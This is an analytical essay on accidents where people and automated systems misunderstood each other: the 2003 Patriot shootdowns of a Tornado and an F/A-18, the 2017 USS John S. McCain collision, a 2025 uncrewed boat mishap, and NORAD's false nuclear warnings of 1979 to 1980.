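At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF board of inquiry's findings, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile (which homes in on radar signals) heading straight for them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

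The track met all the criteria, and the rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defence, so they fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, just as the pilot began his descent, and killed him and his navigator instantly. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed reckless to the crew, who believed the track was a missile aimed at their own radar.

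The two crews had opposite beliefs about whether the Tornado was identifying itself as friendly. Its navigator had checked his IFF switches at the appropriate times, and ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, so the airmen had good reason to think it was working. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home with a broken IFF, but the airmen had no reason to follow them unless they knew it was broken.

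The battery could send queries in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. This may be why the crew had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes.

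The board listed eight contributory factors and didn't rank them.

| Contributory factor | What the board found |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much too broad for the known Iraqi threat. |
| Rules of engagement | They weren't robust enough to stop a crew firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised on generic threats, with little on false alarms. |
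| Autonomous operation | The crew lacked a wide picture of the airspace. |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes. |
| The Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew didn't know about. |
| Routing and airspace control | The published procedures ignored the batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire. |
| Orders and instructions | Guidance on flying without IFF was misleading. |

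"Autonomous" in this list means that the battery was working apart from its battalion, not that the computer decided to fire. Scharre (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and a person accepted the computer's identification and approved the shot.

Officials at US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the failed transponder had caused the misidentification and that the crew had acted within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the launch. But an air-defence system must be able to handle a broken transponder. The Tornado was flying the published speed and height for a return to base, which took it into a descent that matched the Patriot's criteria for an attacking missile. Mode 1 codes might not have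 helped much that night, because a loss of power could have disabled both Mode 1 and Mode 4.

Scharre treats the shootdown as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for small failures combining in a complex system that leaves people little time to step in. The term fits the Tornado case quite well, though it can make the outcome sound more inevitable than it was. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter, and it was possible to tighten them before the war.

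Pilots were now worried about the Patriots too. Soon afterwards, a Patriot battery's radar tracked a US F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot disabled the radar with a radar-seeking missile. No soldiers were hurt. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* thought the pilot may have mistaken the battery for an Iraqi one. In The National Interest's *Fact*, another F-16 pilot complains that the Patriots had been "locking us up on a regular basis".

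### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado was lost, commanders told Patriot batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that a battery could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". The commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target before a launch.

The rule was at most ten days old on 2 April, when two US Navy F/A-18s flew past Karbala on their way back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a short public summary of Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the air-defence command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the people at all three sites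 "increasingly confident" that they were right.

Two reports are better than one only if the same thing is unlikely to mislead both observers. Scharre warns that copies of an automated system can all fail in the same way, while people tend to make different mistakes. The two batteries used the same kind of equipment, and the second crew may well have known what the first had reported.

Hawley writes that the tactical director, who was running the engagement from the command post, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare to fire. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer was already treating the track as one, so the first available launcher to become ready fired. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, radioed that he could see two missiles rising and tried to evade them, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten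 seconds.

The effect of the order depended on a setting that the order didn't mention:

| Launcher status | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Standby | No launch | No launch |
| Ready | Launch if an operator authorises it | Launch at a track that meets the criteria, unless an operator stops it |

With a battery in automatic mode and a hostile track on the screen, going to "ready" is the last human decision before it fires, whereas in semi-automatic mode a person still has one more decision to make. Going to "ready" here was a mode error, like entering a descent angle on an A320 while the aircraft is in vertical-speed mode. Hawley thinks the tactical director either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

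To catch the error, the battery operator would have had to state the consequence of the order, for example "we're in automatic, so that will fire". A read-back would have confirmed only the words. The standby rule had also made the error easier to make, because changing a routine setting was now enough to fire. Commanders wanted the rule to give people time to think, but the order that ended standby still sounded like an order to prepare.

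The order itself is well supported. According to the Central Command summary quoted by NBC News Clone, the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles left their launchers. The summary describes this as a violation of the procedures for obtaining launch status but doesn't explain how. It mentions no separate order to fire, as one would expect if the change of status itself triggered the launch.

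The officer's intention is less certain. The same summary says that the centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests they meant to shoot. The Washington Post reports that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Only Hawley says that the tactical director wanted only to prepare for a launch, and he doesn't quote the director. He was well placed to know, since the Army had asked his laboratory to study the shootdowns, and his account explains why "launch status" and an actual launch came so close together. The mechanism is well enough established to learn from, and the misunderstanding is probable, though the evidence for it comes from one informed witness.

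The accounts also differ on what the batteries had detected. Central Command said that the crews had mistaken the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley says that there was no missile and that radar interference had created a false track. The interceptor, a newer type called PAC-3, turns on its own seeker near the target and has to hit the target directly. In Hawley's account, the seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found White's aircraft. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit a jet.

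The tactical director still had a chance to abort after the launch. An Army board of inquiry thought he had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand because he hadn't, although Central Command's spokeswoman said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight. To stop the engagement, the director would have had to realise within seconds that he had ordered a launch, and then that the target was false.

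### Crews trained to trust the system

Hawley argues that both crews did what the Army had taught them. In 2004 the head of air defence training at Fort Bliss asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that it is unrealistic to expect this of anyone. People who watch an automated system for hours while nothing happens lose track of the situation, and when something goes wrong they notice late and need time to work out what is happening.

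In Hawley's view, the Army had made the problem worse after 1991 by using less experienced crews and cutting their training. The remaining training aimed to certify people for the duty roster and consisted largely of drills they could complete by rote. The Army then routinely reassigned soldiers before they became proficient. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to. The operator who approved the shot at the Tornado had the authority to refuse it, but had learned to act fast and trust the symbol on the screen.

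Hawley had warned of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. After the shootdowns, he noticed the paper on the desk of a senior specialist from the Army's investigation, who told him he had predicted everything that happened. This account is Hawley's own, and it flatters him. Elsewhere he is more modest, saying that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of error people will make but not when or how often.

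The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, supports much of this in the public summary of a classified report. It found that the Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", that operators were "trained to trust the system's software", and that this approach suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting. Over 30 days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

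A crew could find the system reliable and still be badly misled by it. Two wrongful shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But the crews fired at only 11 targets, nine missiles and two friendly jets, so 18% of their engagements were mistakes. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 1% of engagements. A crew deciding whether to believe a missile symbol needs to know the share of engagements that are mistakes, which depends on how many real missiles are in the sky. That share would be a rough guide at best, because the number of false symbols that crews didn't fire on is unknown.

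More scepticism might not have saved the Tornado crew. The Patriot operators had a minute, a relayed radio link and no IFF reply, so a doubtful operator would have had few ways to settle the doubt. The Defense Science Board called a Patriot battery on the battlefield "very much alone". It found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft largely lacked the links and shared data that commanders assumed they had. It also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley says he no longer knows what training would adequately prepare people for this kind of supervision.

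*Machine Failing (2024)* looks further back, at how the armed forces buy and develop software, and uses the 2003 shootdowns as one of its four cases. Hawley similarly complains that the Army fixes its requirements early and tests a system with real operators only when it is nearly finished and there is little time or money left to change it.

### The same choices on Navy ships

CSET compares the Patriot with Aegis because the two systems offer nearly the same levels of automation under different names.

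| Who does what | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person identifies the track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies it | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special | Automatic engagement mode |

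The services used these options differently. The Army favoured the automatic setting and taught crews to trust it. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty and told them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't reply.

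The same Navy manual called for caution only when there was time for it. If time is short and the correct reply doesn't come, it says, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Tornado crew gave no reply, so that rule would also have treated their aircraft as an enemy.

CSET concludes that neither approach is safe on its own, and it cites the Vincennes as the Navy's failure. It also says that Aegis had identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, but the system couldn't do that. Comparing the two services helps show how much depends on training and staffing when the equipment is similar. It can't show which service had the better policy, because there are only a few accidents to compare, and ships and land batteries face different threats and have different people to call on for help.

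### When there is no time to deliberate

The case for automatic fire is strong, and too little trust in such a system is also a risk. The Army's 2002 guidance justified the mode by noting that a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes the general point that including a person in the firing sequence slows it down and makes a successful intercept less likely. Despite his criticism of the Army, Hawley also thinks that ballistic missile engagements are too fast and complicated for people to control each step, and that a mass attack could overwhelm a crew that tried.

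The results in 2003 partly support this. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or casualties. A slower procedure might have let one through. But the Iraqis never launched the kind of mass attack the mode was meant for, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and was using the system in semi-automatic mode.

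Allowing automatic fire only at ballistic missiles and requiring human approval for everything else would be sensible, but it wouldn't have saved White. The batteries that fired at him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer had misclassified his track as one. Any rule based on the type of target depends on the computer classifying targets correctly.

After 2 April the Air Force, which had authority over Patriot operations, forbade batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to get permission first, and that the decision in effect removed the Patriot from the war. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

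### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, US commanders also barred crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic modes, according to The National Interest. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado so that any IFF failure would set off a cockpit warning. Both recommendations directly address the Tornado crew's false belief about their own equipment. In 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was carrying them out.

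The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft, and improving the links between air-defence systems. It also recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which would require new software and displays as well as training.

Hawley reports that the Army added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and began teaching operators how to question the computer's classification. He thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system can be wrong. But in 2017 he wrote that training was not much longer than before, that most of the changes were additions to old courses, and that soldiers still moved on too soon. The Air Force still had to authorise every shot.

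The effect of these changes is hard to judge, because neither Hawley nor the Defense Science Board's public summary gives an error rate for crews before or after them. A period without another shootdown would show little, since Patriot crews seldom operate amid both thousands of friendly flights and real missiles. Hawley reports that crews continued to have incidents like those of 2003 in operational tests of new Patriot software, most often when a test departed from its script and presented a situation they hadn't seen in training.

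## Not knowing who has control: USS John S. McCain in 2017 and an uncrewed boat in 2025

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The steering worked throughout, but the crew thought it had failed. They had accidentally transferred control of it to the station next to the helmsman's. As with the Patriot launchers near Karbala, a routine change of settings had an effect that nobody present expected.

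Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau published *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents for the US government, published *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* in 2019.

### Who could take the steering

The ship's steering and propulsion ran on rule-based software. Sailors could steer from five places. The wheel was at the helm station on the bridge, where one sailor handled both steering and throttles in open water. In tighter waters, a second sailor at the neighbouring "lee helm" station usually took the throttles. Aft steering, a compartment beside the steering motors, was a backup.

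Sailors passed control between stations through menus on touch screens. An NTSB passage quoted in the forum thread *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* describes how they normally transferred the throttles. The sailor giving up control chose a propeller shaft and offered it to the other station. An indicator blinked on both screens until the other sailor acknowledged the offer and confirmed it. They then did the same for the second shaft. The software therefore included a grounding act, since control couldn't move until both sailors had agreed to the transfer.

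The two throttles were normally "ganged", or linked, so that moving one moved both. Transferring control of them broke the link, and the sailor who took over had to restore it by hand.

In computer-assisted manual mode, transferring steering between stations required action by two sailors in different places. In backup manual, which used analogue circuits instead of the steering computer, any station could take the steering without a second sailor's acknowledgement. The written guidance called computer-assisted manual the normal mode, but the McCain's captain preferred backup manual. He told the NTSB that it gave a "more direct form of communication" between the console and the steering, and that other captains preferred it too, according to Soule in *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, one of a series of posts on the official reports.

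### From the captain's order to the collision

By about 0519, the McCain was overtaking the tanker at roughly twice its speed. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the throttles, so he ordered the lee helm to take them over. Splitting the work was normal in busy waters, but nobody had planned to do it then, and the tanker was less than 0.3 nautical miles away on the left.

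The times in the table come from the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau; Professional Mariner, which quotes the NTSB's log; and a mariners' discussion of the report, *The Navy Installed Touch-screen Steering Systems To Save Money*.

| Time | Station with steering | Events |
|---|---|---|
| About 05:20 | Helm | A sailor transfers the port throttle to the lee helm, which unlinks the two throttles. |
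| 05:20:39 | Lee helm | The steering moves too. The rudders go from 3° starboard to the centre. |
| About 05:21 | Lee helm | The helmsman reports a loss of steering. |
| About 05:22 | Lee helm | The captain orders 10 knots. Only the port shaft slows. |
| About 05:23 | Aft steering | Sailors in aft steering take control, as the captain has ordered. |
| 05:23:16 | Helm | The helmsman takes the steering back. |
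| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Aft steering takes control again, with its rudder order set to 33° port. |
| 05:23:43 | Aft steering | The rudders are at 15° starboard. |
| 05:23:58 | Aft steering | The tanker hits the destroyer's port side. |

The boatswain's mate of the watch was helping the lee helmsman with the transfer at the console. Both told investigators that they were transferring control of the throttles, not the steering. The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering by accident, but it couldn't establish who.

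The steering mode changed at the same moment from backup manual to computer-assisted, presumably because backup manual needed a wheel and only the helm and aft steering had one. The screens at both bridge stations would have shown that the lee helm now had the steering. According to Soule's *HRO 9j Collision at Sea*, none of the three sailors at the console reported seeing this.

The helmsman had been holding some right rudder against the current. When his wheel stopped working, the rudders centred and the ship began to drift left. He announced a loss of steering, which was true of his station, but everyone else took it to mean that the ship's steering had failed and began the emergency drill. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau notes that nobody on the bridge checked whether it had. Someone could have asked which station had control of the steering, since the helmsman's screen showed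 this.

The first step of the drill was to press a button marked "emergency override to manual". If the helmsman had pressed it, the bridge would have regained the steering and probably avoided the collision, according to the NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. He didn't press it because he thought it would transfer control to aft steering. The officer of the deck, who was in charge of the watch, told him to skip the step because she believed the ship was already in backup manual. It had been in that mode until control of the steering moved.

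The captain then ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots, and later to 5. He meant both shafts to slow, but the lee helmsman's control slowed only the port shaft. The log shows an order of 44 revolutions a minute for the port shaft and 87 for the starboard. A ship turns towards the side where the propeller pushes less, so the order to slow made the McCain turn faster towards the tanker.

The accounts differ on why the lee helmsman slowed only one shaft. Soule writes that the helmsman controlled only the port shaft, while the Singapore investigators say he had taken over the propulsion without realising that the throttles were no longer linked. The shafts ran at different speeds for more than a minute. When NTSB investigators visited a similar destroyer, they could see the shaft-speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge.

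The attempts to recover control then interfered with each other. The sailors in aft steering took over on the captain's order. Seconds later the helmsman pressed a button and unintentionally brought the steering back to the bridge. He reported that he had control. The captain, who had gone out to the side of the bridge and seen the tanker, ordered 15 degrees of right rudder. Before the helmsman could turn the wheel, the sailors aft took the steering again, still carrying out the captain's earlier order.

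Their rudder order was 33 degrees to port. The NTSB calls this inadvertent, but the Singapore report describes it as a deliberate test of the steering. People on the bridge saw the rudders reach 15 degrees to port before the sailors aft reversed them. The destroyer could still have avoided the tanker until about half a minute before impact, according to the Washington Examiner's *’30 seconds’*. Aft steering took control for the second time 31 seconds before impact.

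### What the tanker's crew thought

The Alnic MC's master saw the destroyer turn and thought it was deliberately cutting across his bow. "Good crossing action, in the middle of a channel," he told his crew sarcastically. Unlike merchant ships, the McCain wasn't broadcasting its identity and position. Nobody on board announced the steering problem by radio, although the captain's standing orders required it.

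The McCain's crew switched on two red lights, the international signal for a ship that can't manoeuvre properly. The other ship's master saw them but couldn't remember when. He still assumed a warship was fast enough to pass safely ahead, and he reduced his engine from full to half ahead only 14 seconds before the impact.

The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau thought the master should have sounded a warning and that stopping the ship would have given him more time. It put another mariner through the same events in a simulator, and he also slowed down instead of turning, but he ordered full astern. The NTSB concluded that the master couldn't reasonably have recognised the danger in time. The NTSB's view seems fairer, because the response of one man who knows he is being tested in a simulator is weak evidence of what a master would do in ordinary traffic.

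### How much to blame the design and how much the crew

In its 2017 report, excerpted in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), the Navy at first blamed the collision primarily on the crew's "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance". It also criticised the captain for disregarding advice to call up the port-entry team earlier. He had scheduled that team, which included a master helmsman and a designated lee helmsman, for 0600, reportedly to let the crew sleep longer. The 14 people on watch on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24.

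The same Navy report contains good evidence against blaming individuals. It found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and his deputy, had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency. The Maritime Executive reported that the senior officer responsible for training standards on the bridge equipment didn't understand how to transfer steering between stations. If everyone from the newest sailor to the captain lacks the same knowledge, the organisation that trained them is a more likely cause than carelessness.

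The NTSB took that view. It gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The details that Soule takes from its report are striking:

- The helmsman had joined the Navy six months earlier. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had a different steering system.
- The captain signed the boatswain's mate's qualification card on the day he arrived.
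- Sailors could qualify without ever showing that they could transfer control between stations.
- The operating procedures had no steps for linking the throttles and no warning that some actions unlinked them. The screen had a "ganged" indicator, but the technical manual didn't explain what it meant.

Other critics blamed the equipment. Paradies (2017), whose firm sells methods for investigating accidents, argued that the Navy had missed a human-factors problem, meaning a poor fit between the equipment and its users. A ProPublica investigation republished by gCaptain called the bridge system "a welter of buttons, gauges and software" whose design left sailors vulnerable to these mistakes. The NTSB partly agreed. Task & Purpose quotes its finding that moving each shaft's throttle separately was "unnecessarily complex", and that the lee helmsman could not feel on a touch screen that the throttles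 were mismatched.

But the NTSB didn't include the touch screens in its statement of probable cause. The statement lists backup manual mode as a contributing factor, along with the crew's failure to follow the emergency procedure and their loss of awareness of what was happening around them. The case against the design is also weaker than some coverage suggests. ProPublica acknowledges that the system ran for years without a major incident, although there seems to be no count of minor ones.

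Soule avoids the word "error" because it doesn't explain why an action made sense to the person at the time. He is more interested in why the officer of the deck carried out the captain's order immediately, while the ship was overtaking a tanker. Waiting a few minutes would have made the same mistake at the console much less dangerous. The NTSB also found that changing the controls so close to other ships had increased the risk.

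The console's design and the crew's training are hard to separate as causes, because a well-trained crew could have used this console safely and a clearer console might have made up for the crew's poor training. The strongest complaint about the design is that backup manual mode let one sailor take the steering from another without either of them knowing. Training can make this less likely, but the way to prevent it is to require an acknowledgement before control moves.

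### The return to physical throttles

In 2019 the Navy announced that it would put physical throttles and traditional helm controls back on its destroyers over the next 18 to 24 months, according to ClearanceJobs. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw the Navy's ship programmes, said the fleet's most frequent request had been "just give us the throttles we can use". The Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that he called the existing helm controls "just overly complex".

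Physical levers would have helped with the second half of the accident. Two levers at different heights are easy to see and feel, so the lee helmsman would probably have noticed that he was slowing only one shaft. The levers wouldn't have stopped steering control from moving to another station, which depends on the control software and the mode the captain chooses.

Control systems also differed between ships. Defense Daily's *U.S. Navy Looks to Neck Down 18 Configurations of Ship Control Systems* reports that the Navy later found nine variants on the McCain's class of destroyer alone. A sailor on loan to another ship of the same class could find that the same action at the console had a different result.

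### An uncrewed boat under tow

On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test in California, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical treatment. David Jeans reported the accident for Reuters on 20 August, citing four people familiar with it.

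The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* gives the reported cause as an inadvertent command to the boat and a breakdown in communication between its onboard systems and external autonomy software. On such boats, autonomy software typically decides where to go, while the onboard systems run the engine and rudder. It is unclear whether the autonomy software used written rules or trained models.

The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than for anything in the McCain case. The explanation appears to come from a single source with direct knowledge, who blamed a mixture of software failures and human error, according to Marine Link. The database entry repeats press reports, so it isn't independent confirmation. The Maritime Executive reports that a person sent the command, but this is also unconfirmed. The Navy appears not to have published a finding on the cause. This accident is separate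 from a collision between two uncrewed boats in another Navy test off California the following month, which received more attention because Reuters had obtained videos of it.

If the reported account is right, several misunderstandings could have made the boat move. The person may have sent a command without realising that the boat would act on it, as the sailor at the lee helm apparently did. Or the onboard systems may have treated a harmless message from the autonomy software as an order to move. A confirmation step might have prevented the first mistake but not the second. To prevent that one, the engineers would have needed to agree beforehand on what each message meant. The captain of the support boat needed to know whether the boat on the tow line could still respond to commands, but couldn't have told by looking at it.

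## False nuclear warnings that people caught, 1979 to 1983

Several times between 1979 and 1983, rule-based American and Soviet computer warning systems showed nuclear attacks that weren't happening. The officers on duty, much like the crews on Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries, had minutes to judge the warnings. These officers judged correctly, and nobody fired.

### How the American system checked a warning

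The American warnings came through NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command for air and missile defence, headquartered inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to a Senate committee, describe a two-step check. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. The two rely on different physical effects, so whatever causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

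NORAD's computers processed the data and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and that centre's alternate in Maryland. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent their data directly to all four posts, so an officer at SAC could compare NORAD's missile count with what those sensors were detecting.

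An intercontinental missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive. A missile from a submarine near the coast would take much less. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) puts the warning from one early coastal radar system at three to seven minutes. The posts had to confer in that time, and did so at three levels.

| Conference | Who joined | Number held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
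|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the President | None |

The 147 conferences on possible threats averaged about two a week, and none concerned a real attack. The duty officers had far more practice with false alarms than the Patriot crews of 2003, whose training hardly covered them.

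### "High confidence in the system"

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In a memo dated the same day, *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat "we have high confidence in the system" and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left.

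The radar had picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. A few weeks earlier, Odom recalled, another radar had correctly reported a track with "high confidence", but the object was falling space debris. A man woken at 4 a.m. could easily confuse confidence that a radar is tracking something real with confidence that somebody has attacked. In the conferences of March 1980, NORAD gave separate judgements on the system and on the threat, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).

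Under the rules, the Pentagon duty officer should have started a higher-level call that included Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. He considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom wrote that the episode had left him "a little disturbed". His one comfort was that the White House communications switch worked and could have put the President on the line instantly. But the President's data would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

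### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The data came from a test scenario that had somehow entered the live system. The staff couldn't tell this from the screens, because a good test scenario looks like a real attack. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that the screens showed a recognisable attack pattern.

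Sensor data showed that the warning was false. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the episode to Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack would not have produced. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no missiles. The Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference, which judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment. In either case, a missile from a nearby submarine might have landed first.

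Unlike the crew of Gettysburg, the officers knew their sensors were working, so the lack of satellite detections was strong evidence that nobody had launched 200 missiles.

Some forces moved before the check was complete. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. PBS, however, reports that missile crews received preliminary launch warnings and that bomber crews manned their aircraft. Brown was better placed to know, but he was writing to reassure the President.

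According to the National Security Archive, the data came from software that was testing NORAD's computers, and nobody could later reproduce how it had reached the live display. The press reported instead that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer but was turned down for lack of funds. It then got a test facility away from the mountain for $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress.

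Before that facility opened, test data went out as real data twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The second time, the testers had briefed every user 72 hours ahead and kept an open voice line to all of them, so everyone recognised the error at once. According to a draft memo in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's file, the error began in a handoff, when staff in the United States told an operator in Australia to throw a switch and he put it in the wrong position. A second memo from the same day says that the order itself was wrong.

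### June 1980: different numbers on every screen

At about 2.26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The table follows Brown's account to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after first false display | SAC | Pentagon centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Display shows 2 missiles, then 200 | Display shows nothing |
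| Under 2 | Bomber crews go to their aircraft and start engines | |
| 6 | Display shows 2,020 missiles | |
| 12 | | Display shows 200 missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Soon after | | Display shows 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which have already landed |
| 32 | | Threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Alert ends | |

When SAC telephoned NORAD about the first missiles on its screen, NORAD staff said they had no sign of any. NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed the false figures, and no one there could see what NORAD's equipment was sending to the other posts. The two sides gave conflicting reports even though each described its own screen accurately.

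The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. To show that its lines were open, NORAD continuously sent the other posts a filler message that was identical to a real attack warning except that it had zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random, which turned the filler message into a warning of nuclear attack.

Hart and Goldwater report that the posts disbelieved the figures within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the sequence of a real attack, and different posts were receiving very different figures. The last two reasons depended on the fault being crude. If the chip had sent the same plausible number to every post, the officers could have checked the warning only against the sensors, as in November.

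The conference procedure then caused its own misunderstanding. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also existed to start protective measures, so the Pacific Command followed its procedures for a possible attack and prepared its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. The officer's motive comes only from the senators' account, as Brown's memo describes the conference simply as an upgrade, but both sources agree on why the aircraft took off.

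*3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a NORAD chronology, adds that the Atlantic Command incorrectly reported signs of missiles while the officers were still conferring.

Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the fault recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Engineers had installed a software trap to catch a repeat, but it didn't work. The bomber crews started their engines again, but this time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. GAO counts this as a fifth threat assessment conference, but Brown and Budura record only a missile display conference.

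### What NORAD and SAC changed

The repairs let people at each post see or ask what information the other posts had. NORAD installed a screen showing its outgoing messages and stopped using the attack format for line checks. The posts kept special voice circuits open so they could quickly identify a false display.

SAC also changed its rule for alerting the bombers. Until June, its duty officer had to alert them at any sign of an attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's figures with data directly from the sensors. This formalized what the officers had done in November and on 3 June. The check works only if the second source bypasses the equipment in doubt and the officer knows that source is working. The early-warning radars that watched for intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD, so SAC's direct check for those missiles depended mainly on the satellites.

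The check takes time, and a missile strike would destroy bombers still on the ground. Hart and Goldwater considered SAC's quick response on 3 June prudent for that reason. They also found "an air of confusion" once everyone knew that the figures were wrong, and asked whether the officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first. Brown similarly worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

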